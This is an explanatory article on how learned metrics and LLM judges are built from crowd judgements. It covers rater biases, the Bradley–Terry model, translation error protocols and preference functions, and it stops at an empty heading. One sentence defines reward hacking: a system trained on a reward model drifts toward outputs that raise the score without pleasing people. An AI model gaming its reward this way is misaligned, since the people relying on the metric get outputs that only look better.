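# Learned metrics that imitate human judgement: how they are built from crowd data and where they fail

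## What is a learned metric of human judgement?

A learned metric is a computer program that predicts how people would judge something, such as an image, a translation or a chatbot's answer. Its developers collect judgements from many people and train the program to reproduce them. Researchers use it to compare AI systems and to train new ones, mostly on tasks where checking outputs against an answer key isn't enough to tell which is better.

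An older case from vision research shows the problem that such metrics address. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that draw people's eyes. Researchers obtain the true map by tracking viewers' gaze, and they write programs called saliency models to predict it from the picture alone. By 2018 there were at least ten standard formulas for scoring a predicted map against the true one, and they ranked the same models differently. In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 16 raters a picture, its true map and two predicted maps, and asked which prediction was closer to the true map. Every rater answered 8,400 such questions, covering 400 pictures.

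The researchers then counted how often each formula's choice matched the raters' choice, giving more weight to questions on which the raters agreed. Guessing would score 50%. The best formula, shuffled AUC, scored 72.8%. It checks whether a map has higher values at the spots where viewers looked in a given picture than at spots where they looked in other pictures. The worst formula scored 42.9%, so reversing its choices would have matched the raters better. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard and mathematically sound measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This measures a real property of the maps, but not the resemblance that people see.

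So Xia and colleagues trained a neural network on the raters' answers. On 50 new pictures, the network's choices matched the raters' 88.8% of the time, compared with 71.6% for shuffled AUC. The study and its type of network are now dated, and its group of raters was small and uniform (15 men and one woman, aged 21 to 24). But it measured the gap between a sound formula and what people see, which is the reason for building learned metrics.

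### The five steps

In this field, a metric is any rule that gives an output a number for its quality. People wrote the ten saliency formulas by hand, whereas a learned metric gets its rule from training to match human judgements. These may be choices between two outputs, ratings on a scale, marked errors or a thumbs-up. One rater's judgement is noisy, so developers usually train the metric to match the pooled judgements of several raters.

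Building and using a learned metric takes five steps: collect judgements, turn them into numbers, fit a model, test it on fresh judgements, and use it. The saliency study followed a simple version of these steps, starting with 134,400 answers. To turn the answers into numbers, the researchers took the share of raters who preferred map A and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. If 12 of the 16 raters chose A, the share is 0.75 and the rescaled figure is 0.5. This works because every rater answered every question. When there are many systems and only scattered comparisons between them, developers need a statistical model, commonly the Bradley–Terry model, to place them all on one scale.

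The third step was to fit a network that takes a predicted map and the true map and returns a score between 0 and 1. Xia and colleagues ran two identical copies of the network, one on map A and one on map B, and adjusted their shared settings until the difference between the two scores was close to the raters' figure. For example, if the copies gave 0.8 and 0.4 and the raters' figure was 0.5, the difference of 0.4 was 0.1 too small, and training penalised the square of that error. After training, either copy alone serves as the metric and can score a single map, even though the raters only compared pairs.

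The fourth step checks whether the network has merely memorised its examples. Besides the 50 new pictures, the researchers held back whole datasets, on which accuracy was between 85.3% and 86.0%, and then individual saliency models, on which it ranged from 78.4% to 87.0%. These tests show that the metric carries over to new pictures and new models, but not whether it carries over to other raters, because the same 16 people supplied all the answers. Keeping test data separate from training data is difficult because public collections of judgements overlap. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026), an audit of metrics that score image captions, lists the duplicated samples and proposes ranking a metric on a test set only if its training data contain no samples from that set, and otherwise retraining it on cleaned data first.

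The fifth step is using the metric, which can mean ranking systems, filtering out bad outputs or training another system. A learned metric whose score serves as the training signal for another system is called a reward model. Training pushes that system towards whatever raises the score, even when people would not find the outputs any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

Many developers now skip the fitting step and use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs. They still use human judgements, but later and in smaller numbers. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) built a translation judge on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without training it. They tried many prompts, compared the resulting scores with existing human annotations, and kept a prompt that separated good translations from bad ones well and at low cost.

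### What people care about, and how much of it they notice

A metric can fail to match human judgement because it measures the wrong qualities, or because its score changes too much or too little when the right ones change. When the saliency raters explained their choices, they said they looked mainly at whether the most and least salient regions overlapped with those of the true map. They also preferred compact regions, a clean background, and the right number of regions with simple shapes. In hard cases, they went back to the picture to see which objects stood out. These explanations describe the qualities raters looked for, but not how much overlap a map can lose before people mind.

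Suppose an office manager scores rooms for comfort by their distance from 21°C. Temperature is a sensible thing to measure because people care about it, but this score drops ten points for every tenth of a degree. A room at 21.0° gets 100 and a room at 21.3° gets 70, though hardly anyone could feel the difference. Spending money to recover those 30 points would make almost no one more comfortable. A score with the opposite fault would drop too slowly and rate a room at 26° as nearly perfect. Both scores rank the rooms correctly, so a test that checks only the ranking would miss either fault.

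Video quality researchers measure overall quality separately from noticeable differences. The mean opinion score is the average of viewers' ratings and covers the whole range of quality, while the just noticeable difference marks the point at which a viewer begins to see that a compressed video differs from the original. *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?* (2026) reports that it is still unclear which average rating corresponds to that point. In translation, a similar problem arises with gaps between scores. Metrics have different ranges, so a one-point lead may be obvious to readers on one metric and unnoticeable on another. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) therefore worked out, for popular metrics, how often human judgements confirm a lead of a given size.

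Pairwise choices carry some information about sensitivity. A vote of 16 to 0 suggests an obvious difference, and a vote of 8 to 8 suggests one that hardly matters. An earlier version of the saliency metric used only the clear votes and learned only which map should win. The 2018 version kept the split votes and also learned by how much a map should win. Split votes are hard to interpret, though, because in the saliency data they came mostly from pairs in which both maps were poor, and raters may also split because they care about different things. At least 10 of the 16 raters agreed on 79.5% of the questions, which is well above the roughly 45% expected by chance but short of unanimity.

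### Single outputs and whole systems

A metric can be good at scoring individual segments (sentences or paragraphs) and mediocre at comparing whole systems, or the reverse. Segment-level scores are used to decide whether a particular translation is good enough to publish. System-level scores, which are averages over many segments, are used to decide which of two translation systems to buy.

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly contest for translation metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, sorted the entrants into groups whose results differed by more than chance would explain. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, used as an LLM judge, was in the top group for ranking systems but only the 18th of 38 groups for single segments. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares the meanings of words in a translation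 with those in a human translation, was in the top group for segments and the fourth group for systems.

Averaging may partly explain such splits. If a metric's errors on single segments are random, they largely cancel in an average, but errors that always favour the same system remain however many segments are averaged. The organisers were surprised by the strength of the older metrics and could not fully explain it. They had deliberately picked difficult texts that year, with longer and therefore fewer segments.

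Unlike the GPT-4.1 judge, YiSi-1 also needs a reference, which is a correct answer that somebody prepared in advance. Lavie and colleagues give the example of an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" that a system translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A reference-based metric compares the system's translation with a reference, while a reference-free metric uses only the Italian sentence and the translation. The saliency metric is reference-based, since it always has the true map. When a chatbot plans a holiday, there is seldom a single right answer to compare with, so reference-free scoring may be the only option.

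References help when they are available. TASER, a metric in the same contest that runs on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 0.549 for segment-level accuracy with a reference and 0.499 without. But references also take work to produce, and professional translators wrote the 2025 ones from scratch. For the following year's contest, WMT (2026) planned to supply references for only some of the languages, made from machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also counts answers from another AI system as references.

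### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

Metrics and raters often use different scales, so it is common to compare only the order in which they put things. Kendall's tau does this by looking at every possible pair. Take four translations, A, B, C and D, which people rank in that order from best to worst. A metric gives A 0.9, B 0.4, C 0.7 and D 0.5, and so ranks them A, C, D, B. Four items make six pairs. The metric has four of them the same way round as people do (A over B, A over C, A over D, C over D) and two the wrong way round (B and C, B and D). Tau is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total:

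τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Ties need an adjustment, so several versions of tau exist. A tau of 0.33 means that the metric orders two pairs in three correctly, and real values are often no higher. In *AutoMetrics*, Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM judge on five tasks, including chatbot help, code completion and travel planning, and found taus between 0.025 and 0.334. They chose tau because it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. But tau ignores the size of the differences between scores, so the office manager's absurd comfort score would still get a 1.

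### Why not ask people every time?

Human judgement is slow to collect. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) timed professional translators as they marked errors and gave scores. They took 77.8 seconds per segment when they saw one translation at a time, and 53.7 seconds when they saw three together. Judging a thousand segments from each of 20 systems would take about 430 hours at the slower pace and about 300 at the faster one.

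*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) estimates that human evaluation costs more than $1,000 and takes several days per thousand items, while an LLM judge costs $10 to $50 and takes a few hours. These are rough ranges from earlier literature, and the cost of human evaluation depends heavily on who the raters must be. Labelling by expert oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026).

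Scale is probably the harder obstacle, because developers want a judgement of every new version of a system they are improving, and training may require one for every output. The saliency raters had to spend at least five seconds on each question, or more than eleven and a half hours per person. The trained network needed about 8.5 milliseconds per map, so it could score all 2,800 of the study's predicted maps in under half a minute.

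A learned metric can reduce variance but introduce bias, as the set-up in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows. Suppose people have rated two systems' translations of the same L texts. The average difference in ratings is an unbiased estimate of how much better one system is, but its variance is proportional to 1/L, and L is small because human ratings are expensive. A metric can score translations of a much larger number of texts, M, so its average difference has very little variance. However, that average converges to the gap in metric scores, and scoring more texts doesn't correct any difference between that gap and the one people would report.

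## How do crowd judgements become numbers?

The saliency study could use simple vote shares because every rater answered every question. In most projects, though, each rater sees only a small part of the material, and some raters are harsher than others. How developers ask for a judgement limits what they can learn from it, and their method of converting the answers into numbers adds assumptions.

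### Ratings, choices and marked errors

The simplest kind of judgement to collect is a rating. A rater sees one output and gives it a number, either on a short scale with labelled steps (a Likert scale, often 1 to 5) or on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. Ratings record a level of quality, so they can show that two outputs are both poor. The work also grows only in proportion to the number of systems. But people use the numbers differently. *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (Yasuda and Toda, 2024) lists several known biases in ratings of synthetic speech. Raters bunch their scores together, shift them all up or down, or stretch them to fill the scale whatever the real range of quality. The steps between labels aren't equal either. A speech system's 4.1 in one listening test therefore can't be compared with another's 4.1 in a different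 test.

A pairwise judgement needs no rating scale, because the rater compares two outputs with each other. Researchers use a separate test, asking whether two outputs look the same at all, to find just noticeable differences. Pairwise judgements can require many comparisons, since 27 systems make 351 pairs. Yasuda and Toda reduced this to 83 pairs by sorting the systems as the votes came in. Each pair got between 30 and 663 votes, with the most going to close contests. Choices also don't show how good either output is, and a single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers, lets them vote for either answer, a tie, or "both bad". An analysis of its votes, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), counts a tie as half a win for each side and discards the "both bad" votes, which are the only ones that describe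 absolute quality.

Raters can also mark errors by highlighting the faulty words and grading how serious each fault is. This shows developers where an output went wrong, which helps them fix it, but it doesn't record what the output did well. At WMT's 2025 contest, literary translations scored higher than those in any other domain. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that raters who look for errors may reward a technically clean translation that loses the author's voice.

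### The Bradley–Terry model

Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Give each system i a positive strength γᵢ, and let its chance of winning be its share of the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If A has strength 7 and B has strength 3, then A wins 70% of the time. Now write each strength as γᵢ = exp(uᵢ), call uᵢ the score, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(uᵢ):

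P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Developers therefore fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores average zero. Solving for the difference gives uᵢ − uⱼ = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that i wins.

To estimate the scores, let wᵢⱼ be the number of raters who chose i over j. If the votes are independent, the likelihood of all of them is the product of their separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum over every ordered pair:

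ln L(u) = Σ wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

The best estimates are the scores that make this sum largest. With two systems and a vote of 70 to 30, the sum is 70 ln p + 30 ln(1 − p), where p is A's chance of winning. Its slope, 70/p − 30/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, so the score difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With many systems, a computer finds the maximum. Two systems that were never compared directly can still be placed on the same scale if a chain of comparisons connects them. But a system that wins every vote has no finite best score, because raising its score always increases the sum. Developers handle this by penalizing extreme scores.

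Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In his model, a rater perceives each output's true score plus normally distributed noise, and picks the output with the higher perceived score. Replacing the normal noise with Gumbel noise gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, and 60 of 100 prefer B to C. The score differences are ln(7/3) = 0.85 and ln(3/2) = 0.41, which add up to about 1.25. The model therefore predicts that 78% of raters will prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. Thurstone's version also gives 78%.

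If 100 raters then compare A with C and only 55 choose A, the model probably doesn't describe these votes, because sampling error would produce a mismatch this large only about once in 300 such experiments. Refitted to all three results, it predicts 62%, 52% and 63%, each about eight points from the observed rate. Changing to Thurstone's version wouldn't help because, as Fang and colleagues explain, all models of this family imply that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates, here 70%. A true rate of 55% would still be consistent with the ranking A, B, C, but it would break that rule, so no single score per system could reproduce the sizes of the preferences.

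The votes alone don't show why preferences conflict. Raters may attend to accuracy when comparing one pair and to style when comparing another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason preferences can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The crowd may also contain groups with lasting differences in taste. The same paper cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify such groups and that researchers need rankings of at least three outputs.

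Developers can check whether the model fits the data. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits the model to some of the comparisons and tests it on the rest, against a baseline that reuses each pair's observed win rate. If the baseline predicts better, the model is suspect. Developers can also look for loops in which the differences don't add up. In the example, adding the differences between A and B and between B and C gives 1.25, but the direct vote between A and C gives only 0.20.

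### Scoring a translation by its errors

In translation, the main error-marking protocols are MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) and ESA (Error Span Annotation). An MQM rater highlights each error and labels it with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then computes the score:

MQM score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) generally subtracts 5 points for each major error in a translation and 1 for each minor error. For example, a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7. But a minor punctuation error loses only 0.1 points, and a segment too garbled to mark loses 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so no segment can lose more than 25 points.

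The designers chose these weights rather than learning them from raters. The MQM standard recommended 10 for a major error. Freitag and colleagues kept minor errors at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and settled on 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and the ability to tell systems apart. Nobody had asked readers whether one major error bothers them as much as five minor ones. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared three sets of weights and also chose by stability, keeping 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors. The exact weights may matter little for ranking whole systems, since Freitag and colleagues got almost the same order from major errors alone. They matter more for a single translation with several small faults, and a metric trained on MQM scores reflects the designers'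 trade-off as well as the raters' observations.

The formula can also lower a score when the translation is no worse. If a text with two major errors is repeated, its score falls from −10 to −20. One mistake can also count twice. In an example from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The wrong verb required the wrong auxiliary, so the rater marked both as errors.

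An ESA rater marks errors as minor or major without categorising them, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. The rater who marked two errors in the burrata sentence gave it 70. This lets raters decide how much the errors matter after looking at them closely. Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English–German translations by 12 systems and one human, using Kendall's tau to measure segment-level agreement with WMT's earlier MQM annotations. The ESA raters' own scores reached 0.227, compared with 0.170 when the MQM formula was applied to the errors they had marked. With a second group of raters the gap was much smaller, 0.250 against 0.236. ESA was also quicker, typically taking 34 seconds per segment against 49 for MQM, and it doesn't need raters trained in error categories.

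Both protocols depend heavily on who does the marking. WMT's MQM raters marked 3.37 errors per segment on this material, but the raters Kocmi and colleagues hired to repeat the MQM annotation marked only 0.53. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tested its RATE protocol with highly skilled professional translators. They found 90% of the errors marked in WMT's ESA data, while the WMT raters had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found. A passage may therefore be unmarked just because the rater was less thorough.

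WMT has nevertheless moved mostly to ESA. In 2025 it used MQM for only two language pairs. For 2026 it planned a contrastive form of ESA, in which raters see competing translations together. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting data contain 561,481 marked errors in 102,060 annotated items, and that none of the errors has a category.

### Harsh raters and careless raters

Six professional translators marked the Chinese–English translations for Freitag and colleagues. Their average penalties ranged from 3.50 to 6.27, even though each translator marked about the same number of segments from every system.

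A common correction is z-normalisation, which replaces each score x with its distance from that rater's own average, measured in that rater's standard deviations:

z = (x − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose one rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. An 85 from the first and a 70 from the second both become a z-score of 1. This correction can change which system ranks first. In WMT's 2020 Chinese–English results, DeepMind's system was first on raw scores but sixth on z-scores, while VolcTrans rose from fifth to first. The eight machine systems in that comparison were within 1.5 points of each other on a 100-point scale, so even small corrections could reorder them.

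Z-normalisation works best when raters have seen material of similar quality. If one rater got mostly bad translations, subtracting that rater's low average would erase a real difference in quality. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), who describe WMT's current annotation tool in *Pearmut*, warn that random assignment can give a pessimistic rater more output from one system than from others. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a more elaborate correction, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of hateful comments. The model estimates each rater's severity together with the thresholds between neighbouring points on the scale, so the step from 1 to 2 may be larger than the step from 2 to 3.

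To catch raters who aren't paying attention, organisers also plant control items with a known answer. In the 2024 ESA study, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of a translation with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense", and showed raters both versions. The original got the better score in 86% of cases under ESA and 78% under MQM. The raters were hired translators, bilingual speakers and experienced MQM annotators, so one failed check is weak evidence of carelessness.

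The same study had raters annotate the same documents again two months later. The correlation between a rater's first and second scores was only 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM, though MQM was slightly more consistent by Kendall's tau (0.21 against 0.15). Only 29% of the errors that MQM raters marked on one occasion overlapped with an error they marked on the other. Repeated annotation measures how much of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency, and averaging the repeats reduces that part.

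For WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues dropped the damaged translations because they were costly and unreliable. Instead, every rater for a language rated one shared set of items, which let the organisers estimate each rater's bias. They also had every segment annotated twice to measure agreement.

Noise also determines how many judgements a project needs. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing their full ranking with an expected tau of 0.9 would take 951 MQM ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. With a fixed budget, they found it better to rate three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than long stretches from a few documents, and to use the same sentences for every system.

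### The argument against averaging ratings

After these corrections, most projects average the ratings and call the system with the highest average the best. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that this can misrepresent what raters prefer, even when every rater is careful and honest. They treat a rating as an estimate of utility, the benefit a person gets from an output. Averaging ratings across people then requires their units of utility to be comparable.

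Suppose three raters score systems A and B from 0 to 100. The first gives A 62 and B 58, the second gives A 71 and B 67, and the third gives A 20 and B 90. Two of the three prefer A, but B has the higher average, 72 to 51. That result might be right if the third rater really cares far more, but not if this rater just uses more of the scale, and we can't tell which is true from the scores alone. Z-normalisation would give all three raters the same spread, but that assumes they care equally. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that it can't correct the scores of a rater for whom a ten-point gap means more in one part of the scale than in another.

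Likert scales have a further problem that arises even with a single rater and perfectly equal steps. Assume that the rater feels a value between 0 and 5 for each story and rounds it up to the next whole number. Systems X and Y each write two stories:

| | First story | Second story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, value to the rater | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| X, Likert rating | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Y, value to the rater | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
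| Y, Likert rating | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The rater gets more from X, but Y has the higher average rating because rounding adds 0.9 to the rating of each Y story and only 0.1 to that of each X story. Collecting more stories of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain. This kind of reversal can happen only when the true gap is less than one point on the scale, so it can affect comparisons between similar systems, the kind researchers make most often.

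How much damage this does in practice varies. Freitag and colleagues found that when professional translators used a seven-point scale, their average scores ranked systems much as MQM did. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) acknowledges that averaging a "disagree" and a "strongly agree" into "agree" hides a difference of opinion, but suggests that both the average and the separate answers may be useful.

For tasks such as translation, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose keeping ratings but using a continuous scale and showing every rater a best and a worst possible answer, so that all raters share the same endpoints. They also require that no single output be bad enough to make a system unusable, because an average can't represent an output that bad. A chatbot that occasionally insults customers may be worthless however good its other answers are. Counting pairwise wins has the same weakness, since a system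 can win most comparisons and fail disastrously in the rest.

Open-ended tasks have no agreed best answer to show raters, so one proposed method for them is system-level probabilistic assessment. Each rater reads several outputs from each of two systems and estimates, from 0 to 100%, the chance that one system writes better than the other. Researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. Raters decide for themselves how to weigh occasional very bad outputs against good typical ones.

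Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tried this with 90 crowd workers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The researchers expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat the smallest, and people to tie with the largest. The new method matched all five expectations, while five-point ratings matched two and put the human stories significantly below the largest model's. This is good evidence that the format matters, but the expectations were assumptions drawn from earlier research, and the tie means only that the study found no significant difference.

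The method estimates how likely a preference is but not how large, so it can't show whether a better system is worth a higher price. It also needs many different raters who understand probabilities. In a similar test with images, people who had seen only one example from each system were surprisingly sure of their choice, so the researchers recommend showing at least four. The answers describe whole systems, but a learned metric that scores single outputs needs judgements of single outputs to train on.

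## How can we learn what people care about?

An overall rating doesn't show what the rater was weighing up, so many forms also ask for scores on separate criteria. Hotel guests rate cleanliness and service as well as the whole stay, and conference reviewers score a paper's soundness before recommending a decision. A preference function is the rule that turns criterion scores into an overall score. MQM's penalties for translation errors are a preference function whose weights the designers chose. With enough completed forms, researchers can instead try to learn the rule from the raters' scores.

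### Where weighted sums go wrong

The usual method is linear regression, which assumes that the overall score is a weighted sum:

overall score = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ and x₂ are the criterion scores. Researchers fit the weights by minimizing the squared errors, and take a larger weight to mean a more important criterion. They often don't check whether a weighted sum suits the data. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites a survey of 83 papers that needed such a check, of which only 15 made it directly.

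Suppose an evaluator scores chatbot answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and clarity, and judges each answer by its weaker score. No weighted average of the two scores can reproduce this evaluator's ranking. The evaluator ranks an answer with scores (3,3) above answers with (5,1) and (1,5), where the first number is accuracy. Equal weights give all three an average of 3. Ranking (3,3) above (5,1) requires more weight on clarity, but ranking it above (1,5) requires more weight on accuracy.

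An additive model can repair this particular case, because it transforms each criterion score before adding. With logarithms, (5,1) becomes 1.61 and (3,3) becomes 2.20, which is the right order. But additive models have limits of their own. Take a hotel guest who scores cleanliness and service from 1 to 3, in that order. The guest prefers (1,2) to (2,1), and (2,3) to (3,2), but prefers (3,1) to (1,3) because a filthy room spoils everything. Write c and s for the points an additive model gives to each level of cleanliness and service. The guest's first two preferences require

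c₁ + s₂ > c₂ + s₁ and c₂ + s₃ > c₃ + s₂

Adding these and cancelling c₂ and s₂ leaves c₁ + s₃ > c₃ + s₁, so the model must rank (1,3) above (3,1). No choice of points gets all three preferences right, although the guest never objects to a cleaner room or better service.

Kitch and Shah use orderings of this kind to prove that additive models can't accurately learn some reasonable preference functions. Even if the model also includes products of criteria, its error can't fall below a fixed level, however much data it has. Without such products, it can also put a fixed fraction of all pairs in the wrong order. The paper describes both errors as comparable to random guessing "up to constant factors", which sounds worse than what the proof establishes. For estimation, the proof guarantees a worst-case squared error of at least 1/18,432 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 0.7%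 of the scale. The true worst case may be far larger. The theorem shows only that more data can't fix a badly chosen model. We need real ratings to measure how much harm the choice does.

Their result on importance has more obvious practical consequences. Suppose an evaluator approves a proposal only if it is both novel and feasible, so the two criteria matter equally. The data contain 60 proposals that are only novel, 20 that are only feasible and 30 that are both. Fitting a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ gives novelty a weight of 0.17 and feasibility a weight of 0.50. Feasibility looks three times as important because the evaluator rejected more proposals that were only novel. With a constant term and 40 more proposals that are neither, the weights are closer but still unequal, at 0.33 and 0.60. Kitch and Shah point out that a published comparison of how experts weigh novelty and feasibility could have got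 its conclusion backwards in this way, though they don't show that it did.

### A more flexible rule

Kitch and Shah assume only that the preference function is isotonic, which means that raising one criterion score while the others stay the same never lowers the overall score. Their method fits such a function in three steps.

The first is isotonic regression, which gives every combination of criterion scores its own value and chooses the values that come closest to the raters' overall scores without breaking the isotonic rule. If papers scored (2,2,3) average slightly less overall than papers scored (2,2,2), the fit will typically give both the same value, somewhere in between. The method allows for thresholds, weakest-link judgements and criteria that reinforce each other. But with six criteria of five levels each, it has 15,625 values to estimate, whereas a linear rule has seven.

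To stop the fit from chasing noise, the second step adds a penalty for departing from a linear rule. The computer looks for an isotonic function f and a linear function g that together minimise

(1/N) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (λ/K) Σ (f(x) − g(x))²

The first sum runs over the N evaluations, where yⱼ is the overall score the rater gave. The second runs over the K different combinations of criterion scores in the data. When λ is zero, the penalty disappears and the result is pure isotonic regression. As λ grows, f moves closer to a weighted sum, and an infinite λ gives ordinary linear regression with no negative weights.

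The researchers then choose λ by cross-validation. They set aside a quarter of the evaluations, fit the function to the rest with each of 20 values of λ, and keep the value that best predicts the held-out quarter. Finally, they refit the function on all the data. A combination that no rater used gets a value halfway between the limits set by its neighbours.

If raters use a weighted sum, this procedure's error is provably within a constant factor of linear regression's. If they use any other isotonic rule, the error still shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but the guaranteed rate is slow. With d criteria and N data points, the bound on the error falls roughly as N^(−1/d), so halving it takes about four times as much data for two criteria and 64 times as much for six.

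### How much the flexibility gains

Kitch and Shah first simulated raters whose rules they knew. The simulations used two criteria with five levels, noisy overall scores, and between 50 and 1,000 evaluations. When the simulated raters used a weighted sum, the new method and linear regression did about equally well. When they judged by the lowest weighted criterion, linear regression had 1.2 times the error of the new method at 50 evaluations and more than 13 times at 1,000. Linear regression stopped improving at around 400 evaluations.

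For real preferences, they used Tripadvisor reviews, where guests rate the whole stay from one to five stars and do the same for value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. They fitted both methods to 80% of the reviews and tested them on the rest. Guests who give identical criterion scores still give different overall ratings, and no function of those scores can predict the difference. They estimated this noise as the lowest error that any isotonic function could reach on the test reviews, and called any error above that level reducible.

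On 332,349 reviews from 2019, the new method reduced reducible error from linear regression's 0.041 to 0.013, or by 69%. On reviews by business travellers, couples and families, the reduction was between 54% and 61%. But total prediction error on the 2019 reviews fell only from 0.245 to 0.217, because most of it was noise. In stars, the typical error fell from about 0.49 to 0.47. Somebody who only wants to predict ratings would hardly notice the difference, and Kitch and Shah suggest that linear regression may be good enough for that purpose.

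The flexible model helps us understand the guests better. With every other criterion at three stars, raising service from one star to two improved the overall rating more than the same step in the other criteria plotted. Going from four stars to five had almost no effect for any of them. A linear rule gives every step within a criterion the same value, so a hotel following it would keep improving what is already good. Flexibility seems to matter more than the particular algorithm, since a neural network constrained to be isotonic had practically the same reducible error, 0.014.

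The evidence from smaller datasets is weaker. On three earlier years of reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, the method cut reducible error by 50% to 82%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On 3,850 evaluations of robot designs for NASA, it made no difference.

The same tools can compare human and machine evaluators. Kitch and Shah took about 27,800 human reviews of ICLR 2024 papers and similar numbers written by two models from that year, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and fitted a preference function to each group. GPT-4o was the most consistent, with a noise level of 0.32, compared with 1.14 for Llama and 1.25 for the human reviewers, who were many different people. Given the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's function typically differed from the human one by about one point on the ten-point scale, and Llama's by 2.3 points. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o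 used a narrower range of criterion scores than people did, so part of its comparison relies on interpolated values. This method is useful for checking an LLM judge, because a judge could score each criterion sensibly and still combine the scores in a way that people wouldn't.

### What the ICLR 2026 reviewers rewarded

The largest peer review dataset in the study has 75,859 reviews of 19,494 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The best λ in cross-validation was zero, and the fully linear rule predicted worse than every other setting.

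Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's predictive power, followed by soundness and then presentation. Kitch and Shah calculated this with Shapley values, which average how much a criterion improves predictions when it is added to each possible set of the others. A criterion can predict the rating without causing it, since a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper may mark down its contribution to match.

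Improving one criterion also raised the overall rating more when the other scores were higher. One more point added about 0.4 when the others were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. This is nearly the reverse of the hotel pattern, in which improvements to something already good had little effect. A metric designer therefore can't assume that a preference function from another field will have the right shape.

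The researchers then asked how often a paper's acceptance depends on how its particular reviewers combine the criteria. They modelled a conference that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average rating. When they replaced each rating with the one the learned function gives for that reviewer's criterion scores and again accepted the top 29%, nearly 16% of decisions changed.

This estimate assumes that decisions follow the average, but at the real conference area chairs make the decisions and can depart from it. It also treats every criterion score as correct and any departure from the common rule as bias, although a reviewer may have had a good reason that the form didn't cover. Rounding probably contributes too, because reviewers could give only even numbers, while the function gives any value in between. If the function's values were evenly spread, a reviewer who followed it perfectly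 and rounded to the nearest permitted rating would still be off by half a point on average. The average departure in the data was 0.9 points. Many papers were also close to the cut-off. In the same model, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one step would flip about 30% of decisions. The 16% is better read as a sign of how fragile these decisions are than as a count of unfair ones. The 1% of reviews that depart from the function by more than three points are more useful to organisers, who can ask someone to look at them again.

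### Asking people to choose between kinds of error

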